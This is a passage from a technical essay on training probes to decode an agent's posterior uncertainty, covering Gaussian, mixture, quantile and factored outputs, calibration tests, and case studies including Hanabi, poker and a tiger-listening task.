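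Subtracting one fitted output from another can give an inaccurate variance. If the object's position has a mean of 10 and a variance of 1, E[s² | m] is 101, and an output 2% too low gives a variance of about −1. Fitting the mean first and then training a second probe to predict the squared residuals is safer. A large mean doesn't by itself make the squared residuals large, although any error in the first probe's mean adds to the estimated variance. The residuals should come from samples that the first probe was not trained on, because overfitting makes training residuals too small.

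The researcher can also divide the values of s into bins and use one-hot labels instead of powers of s. The outputs then form a histogram, which shows two separate peaks where a variance shows only a wide spread. Narrower bins show more detail, but each contains fewer samples.

Conditional mean embeddings extend this idea to lists of features that may be infinitely long. A kernel k(s, t) measures the similarity of two states and corresponds to such a list, φ(s). The embedding is E[φ(s) | m], the average of these features given the memory. Grünewälder, Lever and colleagues (2012) showed in *Conditional mean embeddings as regressors* that the standard estimate of the embedding solves an ordinary regularized regression, with φ(s) as the target and squared error as the loss. For any function h in the kernel's feature space, the expected value of h(s) given m is the inner product of h and the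 embedding.

*Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (Muandet, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2016) explains that the kernel determines how much of the distribution the embedding keeps. A linear kernel keeps only the mean, and *Recursive Estimation of Conditional Kernel Mean Embeddings* (2023) derives ordinary regression as this special case. The kernel (st + 1)² also keeps the second moment. A characteristic kernel gives every distribution a different embedding, so no information about the distribution is lost. The Gaussian kernel, k(s, t) = exp(−(s − t)²/2), is characteristic. At t = 0, its embedding is 0.607 for the object at −1 or +1 and 1 for the object at 0. The minimizer of squared error on these features therefore determines the full posterior over a continuous state, as it does with one-hot labels for a discrete state.

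The estimate is a weighted sum of the features of the training states, with weights that depend on the memory. It resembles a particle filter's population of samples, but some weights can be negative, so the result need not be a valid distribution. Grünewälder and colleagues proved that the error shrinks almost in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, which is much faster than earlier proofs guaranteed. However, their proof assumes a finite number of features, and no finite set of features can determine every distribution over a continuous position.

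### Gaussian outputs with a learned variance

A probe can also output the parameters of a density. The table shows what several kinds of probe would output for the object on the line, given ideal training.

| Probe | Object at −1 or +1 | Object at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on s | 0 | 0 |
| Squared error on s and s² | Mean 0, variance 1 | Mean 0, variance 0 |
| One-hot bins | Half in each of two bins | All in one bin |
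| Gaussian density | Center 0, variance 1 | Center 0, variance shrinking toward 0 |
| Mixture of two Gaussians | Narrow peaks at −1 and +1 | One narrow peak at 0 |
| Quantiles at 10% and 90% | −1 and +1 | 0 and 0 |

The Gaussian probe outputs a center μ and a variance σ² for each memory. Apart from a constant, its loss is the negative log-likelihood

½ ln σ² + (s − μ)² / (2σ²)

The expected loss is lowest when μ and σ² are the true conditional mean and variance, even if the true distribution isn't Gaussian. But in the two-place case, the resulting density is highest at 0, where the object never is. When the memory determines the position exactly, the loss has no minimum because it keeps falling as σ² approaches zero, so researchers usually set a lower limit on the variance.

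In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) fitted a network to a sine curve with an amplitude of 0.4 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. With squared error, the network fitted the curve within 100,000 updates. With the Gaussian loss, it still fitted part of the curve badly after 10 million updates and predicted a large variance there.

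The cause is the gradient for the center, (μ − s)/σ². Where the network has not yet learned the curve, it raises σ² to match its errors, which reduces the weight of the samples it fits worst. If it predicts a flat line in one region, its errors there have a standard deviation of about 0.28. Per unit of error, a sample in a well-fitted region then has about 800 times as much influence on the center as a sample in the flat region.

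This failure is particularly misleading for a probe of posterior uncertainty, because the decoded distribution makes the agent look unsure of the state in situations that the probe has stopped learning. In a data set about a sliding object, Seitzer and colleagues found that the neglected samples were the most important ones, because they captured the physical interactions.

To remedy this, they multiply each sample's loss by σ^(2β), treating this factor as a constant when computing gradients. Setting β = 0 gives the ordinary loss, while β = 1 gives the center the same gradient as under squared error. The table shows test results for the sliding object.

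| Loss | Root-mean-square error | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, β = 0 | 0.0192 | 7.97 |
| Gaussian, β = 0.5 | 0.0064 | 9.28 |
| Gaussian, β = 1 | 0.0074 | 6.58 |
| Moment matching | 0.0078 | Diverged |
| Squared error | 0.0068 | None |

Seitzer and colleagues recommend starting with β = 0.5. Moment matching, which fits the mean and variance without using the likelihood, gave accurate means but was unstable in one test, and it underestimated the variance everywhere in another. An accurate mean does not guarantee an accurate variance, so the researcher should check the variance separately, for example by comparing it with the squared errors on held-out data.

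### Mixtures, flows and quantiles

Bishop's solution for the robot arm was a mixture density network. Its output is a weighted sum of Gaussians,

q(s | m) = Σᵢ αᵢ(m) N(s; μᵢ(m), σᵢ(m)²)

where the network computes every weight, center and width from its input, with a softmax for the weights. On the robot arm, a mixture with two components reduced the root-mean-square error of the arm's tip from 0.0578 to 0.0053. The likely reason is that the most probable component gives one of the two real solutions, not their average.

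A mixture density network should have at least as many components as the largest number of separate possibilities for any input. Bishop tested this on a curve where some inputs have three valid outputs. A network with three components modeled all three, and one with five gave almost the same result because it could give the surplus components almost no weight. With little data, though, a component can become extremely narrow around a single training sample, which greatly lowers the training loss but not the loss on new data. *Regularisation of Mixture Density Networks* (Hjorth and Nabney, 1999) develops a Bayesian method of regularizing these networks as an alternative to early stopping.

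Normalizing flows are more flexible still. A flow passes a simple random variable, such as a Gaussian, through a series of invertible functions. The change-of-variables formula gives the density of the result, so training can still use the log-likelihood. Chen, Mu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Flow-based Recurrent Belief State Learning for POMDPs* that Gaussian beliefs put probability on meaningless states between the real possibilities, as in the two-place example. They trained a model with flows to predict how a partly written digit would continue, and its predictions were varied but sharp. Their model learned its own state variables from observations, so this doesn't test recovery of the true hidden state, but a label-trained probe could also use a flow to represent its output distribution.

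Quantile regression doesn't require choosing a density. For a level τ between 0 and 1, the probe outputs a number z, and its loss is τ(s − z) if the state s is above z, or (1 − τ)(z − s) if it is below. Raising z slightly increases the expected loss at a rate of (1 − τ) times the probability that s is below z, and decreases it at a rate of τ times the probability that s is above z. These rates are equal when the probability that s is below z is τ, so the τ-quantile minimizes the expected loss.

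In the two-place case, every quantile level below 0.5 gives −1 and every level above it gives +1. At 0.5, any output from −1 to +1 has the same expected loss, so the median probe's output is arbitrary. Fitting several levels reveals the gap between −1 and +1, but quantiles fitted separately can cross, with the 60% quantile below the 40% one.

Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) use probes of this kind on language models in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*. Finding the spread of a model's possible numerical answers normally requires generating many of them. Their probes instead predict the mean, median and quantiles of those answers from the model's internal representations. They report that the representations carry information about these statistics, including the model's numerical uncertainty. This uncertainty concerns what the model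 would output, and matches the posterior for the true quantity only if the model's own predictions are good.

### Which statistics are easy to decode

In an earlier study, *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024) asked which statistics a sequence model should store. They trained small transformers to predict the next item in sequences from known random processes, then trained probes to predict statistics they had computed exactly, so most of the probes were posterior-trained.

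In one process, each sequence consisted of numbers drawn from a normal distribution with its own unknown mean and precision (the inverse of the variance). Linear probes recovered the sequence's mean and spread well but were less accurate for higher moments of the posterior over the unknown parameters. A probe with one hidden layer did better on these moments, so the linear form of the probe caused at least part of the error. Even if a linear probe can read a mean from the memory, the square of that mean is not a linear function of the mean. A linear probe can therefore fit E[s | m] well but E[s² | m] badly, and so give the wrong variance.

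From the activations at the tenth item, the probe decoded that item perfectly and the mean and spread of all ten easily, but it decoded the first nine items only roughly. This suggests that the network summarized the sequence rather than simply storing a list.

A second process was a hidden Markov model with four hidden states and 64 tokens. The table gives the results for the posterior over the state that produces token n + 1, computed before and after that token.

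| Posterior given | Activations at | Accuracy | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First n tokens | Token n | 90.8% | 0.011 |
| First n tokens | Token n + 1 | 66.6% | 0.072 |
| First n + 1 tokens | Token n | 53.2% | 0.356 |
| First n + 1 tokens | Token n + 1 | 86.5% | 0.066 |

Results in the third row are poor because the activations at token n contain nothing about the next token beyond what the earlier tokens predict. In the second row, the later activations could still encode the older posterior, but predicting what comes next no longer requires it.

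The exact posterior, in the last row, was harder to decode than the forecast in the first row, which the network needs for its own prediction. But posteriors usually vary more once they include the latest token, so some of the difference in squared loss may come from the targets' greater variance. R² would have corrected for this.

In the third process, points came from one of 784 possible rectangles, and the probe had to output the posterior over all of them. With rectangles on an evenly spaced grid, accuracy rose from 87.3% after 20 points to 99.5% after 50, and the squared loss fell from 0.173 to 0.008. This is impressive for a distribution over 784 possibilities, but the probe did best after 50 points, when there is usually little uncertainty left to recover.

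### Factored outputs

Even a probe that outputs probabilities can lose part of the distribution if it predicts each part of the state separately. Suppose one of two objects is always on the left and the other on the right. The agent doesn't know which is where, so "left, right" and "right, left" each have probability 0.5. A probe with a separate softmax for each object correctly gives each one a 0.5 probability of being on the left.

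Both outputs are calibrated, and each gives the correct probabilities for its own object. But multiplying them gives each of the four combinations a probability of 0.25, so the product gives a probability of 0.5 that the objects are in the same place, which never happens. The entropy of the product is 2 ln 2, or 1.386 nats, while the true entropy is ln 2, or 0.693 nats.

The sum of the separate cross-entropy losses is the cross-entropy of the product, so training can at best make each marginal (the distribution of one part alone) correct. The remaining misfit is

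Σᵢ H(Sᵢ | m) − H(S₁, …, Sₙ | m)

This measures how much the parts still depend on each other given the memory. It is zero only if they are independent given the memory, which includes every case where the memory determines the state. If one coin flip decides the places of ten objects, the true entropy is 0.693 nats, but the product of the ten separate distributions has an entropy of 6.93 nats. Making the probe deeper doesn't help, because the restriction is in its output.

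Removing impossible combinations and rescaling the rest gives the correct answer in the example with equal odds, but it can produce an overconfident distribution when the odds are unequal. Suppose the agent's evidence gives "left, right" a probability of 0.8. The separate outputs are then 0.8 for the first object on the left and 0.8 for the second on the right. Multiplying them gives 0.64 for "left, right" and 0.04 for "right, left", which rescale to 0.94 and 0.06. Both outputs were correct, but the procedure counted the same evidence twice. Okcu and colleagues combined their probes for position, key and door in this way. If the activations determined the state, as they probably did before reasoning, perfect probes would have lost nothing, but with imperfect probes the rescaling could have distorted the entropies.

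A single softmax over all combinations avoids the problem but quickly becomes too large. Two objects in a grid of 39 cells have 1,521 combinations, and five have about 90 million. Adding a target that depends on both objects needs fewer outputs. If left is −1, right is +1 and the objects are always on opposite sides, the product s₁s₂ is always −1, and a regression on it outputs −1. The product of the separate means is 0, so the covariance is −1. Muandet and colleagues describe the general version, which subtracts the embedding of the product of the marginals from the embedding of the joint distribution. With characteristic kernels on both variables, the difference is zero only if the variables are independent.

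Bishop points out that a mixture can also represent dependence between outputs, even when the outputs are independent within each component. In the two-object example, one component can represent "left, right" and the other "right, left", each with a weight of one half. An autoregressive probe, which predicts the first object and then the second given the first, can also represent this distribution exactly.

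## Tests that tell the cases apart

A decoded distribution can differ from the exact posterior because the memory has lost information, the training sample was small, the probe has the wrong form, or the probe's output leaves out part of the distribution. No single measurement distinguishes these causes, but in a solvable environment a few easy tests can rule out most of them.

### Log loss and its floor

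The researcher subtracts H(S | history), the loss of an ideal observer, from the probe's average log loss on held-out episodes. The difference equals the information loss plus the misfit. If it is zero within sampling error, all four causes are negligible on average. The only remaining objection is that the probe may have done the inference itself.

A held-out loss clearly below the floor indicates an error, such as a mistake in the filter or episodes shared between the training and test sets. Hennig and colleagues faced a similar problem in their second task, where reward size changed in blocks of five trials. Their filter did not account for the length of a block, but a network could learn it. They left the first trial of each block out of the score because otherwise the filter's log-likelihood would not have been a true ceiling.

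### Calibration

If the loss is above the floor, the next step is a reliability diagram. The researcher sorts the held-out outputs into bins and plots the average output in each bin against how often the state occurred. A calibrated probe's points lie on the diagonal. The expected calibration error summarizes the diagram as

Σₖ (nₖ / n) |average output in bin k − frequency of the state in bin k|

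where nₖ is the number of samples in bin k. This estimate is too high for small samples. A perfectly calibrated output of 0.85 still differs from the observed frequency by about 0.03 on average in a bin of 100 samples.

In the two-listen tiger game, a model that doesn't retain the first growl adds 0.145 nats to the loss, and so does an underconfident probe. The table shows that calibration distinguishes the two cases. The outputs in the table are probabilities that the tiger is on the side of the second growl.

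| Memory and probe | Excess loss | Calibration error | Output when growls agree | Output when growls disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net count, perfect probe | 0 | 0 | 0.970 | 0.5 |
| Last growl, perfect probe | 0.145 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Net count, timid probe | 0.145 | 0.170 | 0.742 | 0.5 |
| Fading trace, logistic probe | 0.001 | 0.012 | 0.969 | 0.545 |

(The fading trace is a simple untrained memory, explained below.)

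A calibration error well above sampling noise proves that there is some misfit. If the error shrinks as the researcher adds training data, the small sample was the cause. But a calibration error of zero does not rule out information loss, as the probe on the last growl shows.

A researcher can detect this by drawing separate reliability diagrams for different histories. When the growls agree, the tiger is on the side of the second growl 97% of the time. When they disagree, it is there 50% of the time. The probe's 0.85 is too low for the first group and too high for the second. This check requires a record of the history, but not a Bayes filter.

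### Comparison with the exact posterior

The average KL divergence of the decoded distribution from the exact posterior equals the excess log loss in expectation, but it is much less noisy because it doesn't depend on which state occurred. For the last-growl probe, the difference between the probe's loss and the ideal observer's on the same sample has a standard deviation of 0.52 nats. The KL divergence has a standard deviation of only 0.11 nats across histories, so the researcher needs about a twentieth as many samples for the same precision. She can also average the KL divergence separately over different kinds of history to see where the probe goes wrong.

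Next, the researcher fits the same probe twice, once to true states and once to exact posteriors, with the same memories, loss and penalty. Both fits have the same optimum in any probe family, so if they differ on held-out data, the cause is probably label noise in a finite sample. If they agree but don't match the exact posterior, the likely cause is information loss or the probe's form. Trying other probe families may then show whether the form was the cause.

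### Raw histories and untrained networks

One test compares a probe on the agent's memory with a probe on the raw history. If the raw-history probe has a lower loss, the agent may have lost information or stored it in a form that is harder to read. If a simple probe does equally well on both, its success on the memory is little evidence that the agent has done any inference.

An untrained network can be a strong baseline. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) froze the recurrent part of their agents at its random starting weights and trained only the layers around it. The agents recalled observations over hundreds of steps and performed about as well as fully trained ones on most of a wide range of partially observable tasks. However, Wang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which agents with frozen networks failed at counting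 tasks.

One kind of network they froze stores a weighted sum of past inputs, in which older inputs count for less. The fading trace in the table is a version that stores a single number. At each growl, it multiplies its old value by 0.9 and adds 1 for left or −1 for right. After two growls it can be 1.9, 0.1, −0.1 or −1.9, a different value for each history. A logistic probe on this number comes within 0.001 nats of the floor, although the weight of 0.9 does not come from the tiger problem.

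A low probe loss is more informative when the researcher also reports the same probe's loss on an untrained copy of the network. Control tasks with random labels address a different problem, memorization by the probe.

### Equal best guesses, different uncertainty

The last comparison uses histories that have the same most likely state but different exact posteriors. If the tiger stays behind one door and the agent listens three times, the probability of "left" is 0.85 when the net count is 1 and 0.995 when it is 3.

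Suppose the agent stores only its best guess, which is right 93.9% of the time. An ideal label-trained probe then outputs 0.939 for both counts. It is calibrated, and its average divergence from the exact posterior is only 0.046 nats, but it gives the same output for a doubtful "left" and a nearly certain one. If the decoded probability instead rises from 0.85 to 0.995 between these cases, the memory must hold more than a best guess.

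### Simulation-based calibration

Reliability diagrams work well for a short list of states. For a continuous state, such as a position, researchers can use simulation-based calibration. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues developed it to check software that computes posteriors (*Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, 2018). They draw a parameter from the prior, simulate data using that parameter, run the software on these data, and draw L samples from the resulting posterior. They then count the samples smaller than the true parameter, and this count is the parameter's rank.

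The method also applies to probes. For each held-out memory, the researcher draws L positions from q(s | m) and counts how many are below the true position. This count is the true position's rank. If q(s | m) equals the memory posterior, the true position is one more draw from the same distribution, so every rank from 0 to L is equally likely and a histogram of ranks from many episodes is flat.

The shape of the histogram shows how the decoded distributions are wrong. If they are too narrow, the true position too often lies outside nearly all the samples, so the ranks pile up at both ends. For example, if a probe outputs bell curves with the right center but half the right standard deviation, its 90% intervals contain the true position only 59% of the time. The ranks pile up in the middle if the distributions are too wide, and the histogram slopes if they are too far to one side.

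Talts and colleagues used 10,000 simulations with 100 posterior samples each in most of their experiments. Small errors can be hard to see with fewer simulations. With 1,000 simulations of a disease-mapping model, the histogram showed no obvious problem, but a plot of the cumulative distribution showed a slight excess of low ranks. The simulations also need to be independent, so a researcher testing a probe should use only one moment from each episode.

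Each histogram tests only one number. For the two objects that are always on opposite sides, separate outputs can give two flat histograms even though multiplying those outputs gives the wrong joint distribution. The theorem holds for any function of the state, so the researcher can also rank the distance between the objects, which would expose the error.

A probe can also pass this test when the agent has forgotten an observation. Suppose a position has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the agent makes two observations of it, y₁ and y₂, each with a noise variance of 1. The exact posterior has mean (y₁ + y₂)/3 and variance 1/3. If the agent remembers only y₂, the memory posterior has mean y₂/2 and variance 1/2. A probe that outputs this distribution has a flat histogram. But if y₁ is −2 and y₂ is 2, the probe's distribution has mean 1, while the exact posterior has mean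 0.

### Overconfidence in simulation-based inference

Scientists have already tested this kind of training on a large scale in simulation-based inference, where they can simulate data from any parameter value but can't calculate the likelihood of the data. One method, neural posterior estimation, draws many parameter values, simulates data x from each, and trains a normalizing flow to give the true parameter a high probability given x. The flow is a label-trained probe with x in place of the memory.

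Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, tested this and other methods on seven problems, from a toy example to gravitational waves, using between 1,024 and 131,072 simulations. Their main measure was expected coverage, the share of cases in which the true parameter falls inside the smallest region that holds, say, 90% of the estimated posterior. Coverage below 90% means the estimated posteriors are overconfident on average.

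Every method was overconfident on at least one problem. Overconfidence tended to be worse with few simulations, but using many did not guarantee good coverage. Methods that train one network for all possible data, as a probe is trained for all memories, tended to be less overconfident than those that target a single data set. Averaging the posteriors of five separately trained networks consistently gave higher coverage than a single network did on average, but some of these ensembles were still overconfident.

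These results are a good reason to check every label-trained probe for overconfidence, especially since researchers often have far fewer than 131,072 independent samples. Hermans and colleagues want regions that are never too small, because wrongly excluding a plausible value can misdirect research. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026), a thesis with a chapter based on this work, treats avoiding overconfidence as a more realistic goal than a perfect posterior. But for a researcher who wants to know how uncertain an agent should be, a distribution that is too wide is also wrong.

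Hermans and colleagues note that an estimator that always returns the prior has perfect coverage, so they recommend also reporting the expected information gain, which is the average increase over the prior in the log-probability of the true parameter. In the two-listen tiger game, a probe that always outputs 0.5, the last-growl probe and the exact posterior are all calibrated, but their expected information gains are 0, 0.270 and 0.415 nats.

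### Network size and beliefs

Few studies of decoded beliefs have run more than two or three of these tests. Hennig and colleagues come closest to running all of them. They fitted both a linear probe trained on posteriors and a softmax probe trained on labels. They also varied the size of their networks from 2 to 100 units and trained 12 networks of each size.

Networks with only two units learned to predict reward almost as well as a model that used the exact posterior. But both probes did worse on the small networks, and only larger networks developed fully belief-like memories. A network can therefore predict reward well without storing everything an ideal observer would know. This makes sense because the reward prediction is a single number, while the exact posterior covers 25 states.

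In the 50-unit networks, the label-trained probe came close to the ideal log-likelihood, so a good part of the variance that the posterior-trained probe left unexplained is probably due to its linear form. Fitting one kind of probe to both targets with the same loss would have tested this directly.

Before fitting probes, Hennig and colleagues added noise to each unit's activation, with a standard deviation equal to 5% of that unit's standard deviation. This keeps a probe from identifying a history by tiny differences in the activations. Even so, some untrained networks with suitable random weights had memories that supported good readouts of both the posterior and the true state.

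A comparison without any decoder distinguished trained from untrained networks more clearly. If no reward follows an odor, the exact posterior takes about 15 time steps to return to the state of waiting for the next odor. The trained networks' activity largely did the same, while the best untrained networks took around 200 steps. This is better evidence of learned inference than either probe's score. But the study doesn't report calibration, and its networks took no actions, so it doesn't show whether an agent would use the decoded uncertainty in a decision.

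*Echo of Bayes* reports a close match with exact posteriors in two environments and proposes that the networks' learned memories implement approximate Bayesian inference. Its abstract doesn't quantify the match or specify whether the probes were trained on true states or exact posteriors, so the result is hard to use as evidence for either kind of training.

### Learned beliefs in Hanabi

A larger test uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and give a limited number of hints. In *Learned Belief Search*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict a player's own cards, using the true hands as labels. The model corresponds to the raw-history baseline, not to a probe of an agent's memory, because it has its own recurrent network and reads the full history.

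The model predicts the cards one at a time, from oldest to newest, so it can represent dependence between them. Hu and colleagues measured its cross-entropy per card over 1,000 games. They compared this with the cross-entropy of the exact posterior, which takes into account what the partner's actions reveal, and of a simpler belief based only on the hints and the cards still unseen.

The learned model was considerably better than the simpler belief, so it had learned to infer something from the partner's actions. It was still worse than the exact posterior, especially late in the game. This gap comes from the model's network, its training or both, and not from an agent's forgetting. The measured gap may slightly understate the real one, because the exact posterior predicts each card separately, while the model's loss for each card is conditional on the true values of the earlier cards.

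Hu and colleagues used the learned beliefs to search for better moves, which raised the average score from 24.08 to 24.48 out of 25. Search with exact beliefs reached 24.52 but took more than four times as long. With seven cards per hand, search with exact beliefs ran out of memory, but the learned version still worked.

The beliefs were less reliable when the players' behavior changed. The model had learned from games in which both players followed a fixed policy. When both players searched at once, the score fell from 24.48 to 24.34, which Hu and colleagues attribute to inaccurate beliefs. They did not report calibration, so it isn't clear whether the late-game gap comes from overconfidence or from predictions that are too vague.

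### Winning chances in poker

*Emergent World Beliefs* trained a small GPT-2-style transformer on over two million simulated poker hands. For its main test of uncertainty, it fitted a two-layer probe to predict a player's equity, the estimated chance of winning. The training targets were equity estimates from simulations, not true hidden states or exact posteriors. On test data, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with the estimates, which corresponds to about 35% of their variance.

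Equity is an average over the possible hidden cards, so very different distributions over those cards can give the same value. A probe could also predict much of equity from the player's own cards and the cards on the table, without inferring anything from the other players' bets. The best results came from the earliest layers, which is consistent with this simpler explanation.

In the same study, a linear probe identified the rank of the player's hand with about 80% accuracy, and a two-layer probe did so with 98%. The visible cards determine hand rank, so this result doesn't involve posterior uncertainty. A direct test would compare a decoded distribution over an opponent's cards with the exact posterior.

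### An experiment with a moving tiger

A small extension of the tiger problem would allow all of these tests. Suppose the tiger switches doors with probability 0.1 before each growl. After three growls there are only eight histories, and the Bayes filter gives the exact posterior for each. The table shows four of the histories, and the other four are their mirror images.

| Growls, in order | Exact posterior of "left" |
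|---|---|
| Left, left, left | 0.973 |
| Right, left, left | 0.892 |
| Left, right, left | 0.796 |
| Left, left, right | 0.524 |

The order now matters, because recent growls are better evidence of where the tiger is. An ideal observer's average loss is 0.311 nats.

The researcher would probe several memories. Three are simple enough to build by hand: a list of the growls, the last growl alone, and the most likely side alone. The others are a trained recurrent network with 64 units and an untrained copy of it. For each memory, she would vary four things:

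- the target, which is either the true state or the exact posterior
- the sample size, from 100 to 100,000 episodes, with one moment from each
- the probe family, which is linear, logistic or a network with one hidden layer
- the loss, which is cross-entropy or squared error (squared error only for the linear probe, whose outputs can leave the range from 0 to 1)

For the handmade memories, Bayes' rule and the formulas for the best fit give the results with unlimited data.

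| Memory | Probe | Label loss | KL from exact posterior | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of growls | Logistic | 0.311 | 0 | 0 |
| List of growls | Linear | 0.329 | 0.018 | 0.045 |
| Last growl | Any | 0.423 | 0.112 | 0 |
| Most likely side | Any | 0.408 | 0.097 | 0 |

If true labels are enough, changing the target should make no difference in any row once the sample is large. The loss function should matter only where the probe can't represent the memory posterior. With small samples, label-trained probes should be worse. Episodes of ten growls would show this more clearly, because three growls produce only eight different memories and the probe hardly has to generalize. A logistic probe on 64 units has 65 parameters, so if it can represent the memory posterior, its excess loss from label noise should be about 0.03 nats with 1,000 episodes and about 0.0003 with 100,000.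 If a large gap between the two targets remained, the researcher should suspect the filter or the training procedure.

If exact posteriors are needed, the bottom two rows should stay about 0.1 nats from the exact posterior, whatever the target, sample size, probe or loss. Calibration will not reveal this difference. If a model trained with labels on the raw histories reaches a loss very close to 0.311, it can replace the exact posterior as a yardstick, which would weaken the case for the Bayes filter. Getting that close is easy with three growls, but the Hanabi results suggest that a gap may remain in larger environments.

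The first row best supports the view that the uncertainty belongs to the decoder, because the probe reaches the floor on a memory that has only recorded the growls. If this view is right, the untrained network should also do nearly as well as the trained one when the probe is flexible enough. Researchers have to look at the agent's behavior to distinguish a stored record from uncertainty that the agent uses.

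For this last test, she trains the network to choose between opening a door and listening again, with the usual payoffs. After three growls from the left, opening the right-hand door earns about 7 points on average. After growls from the left, right and left, it loses about 12. The tiger is probably on the left in both cases, so the choice should depend on how certain that is. She then replaces the network's memory from the first history with its memory from the second. If the network switches from opening the door to listening, the difference between the two memories affects its decision. If it still opens the door, the probe has decoded a difference in certainty that the network did not use for that choice.
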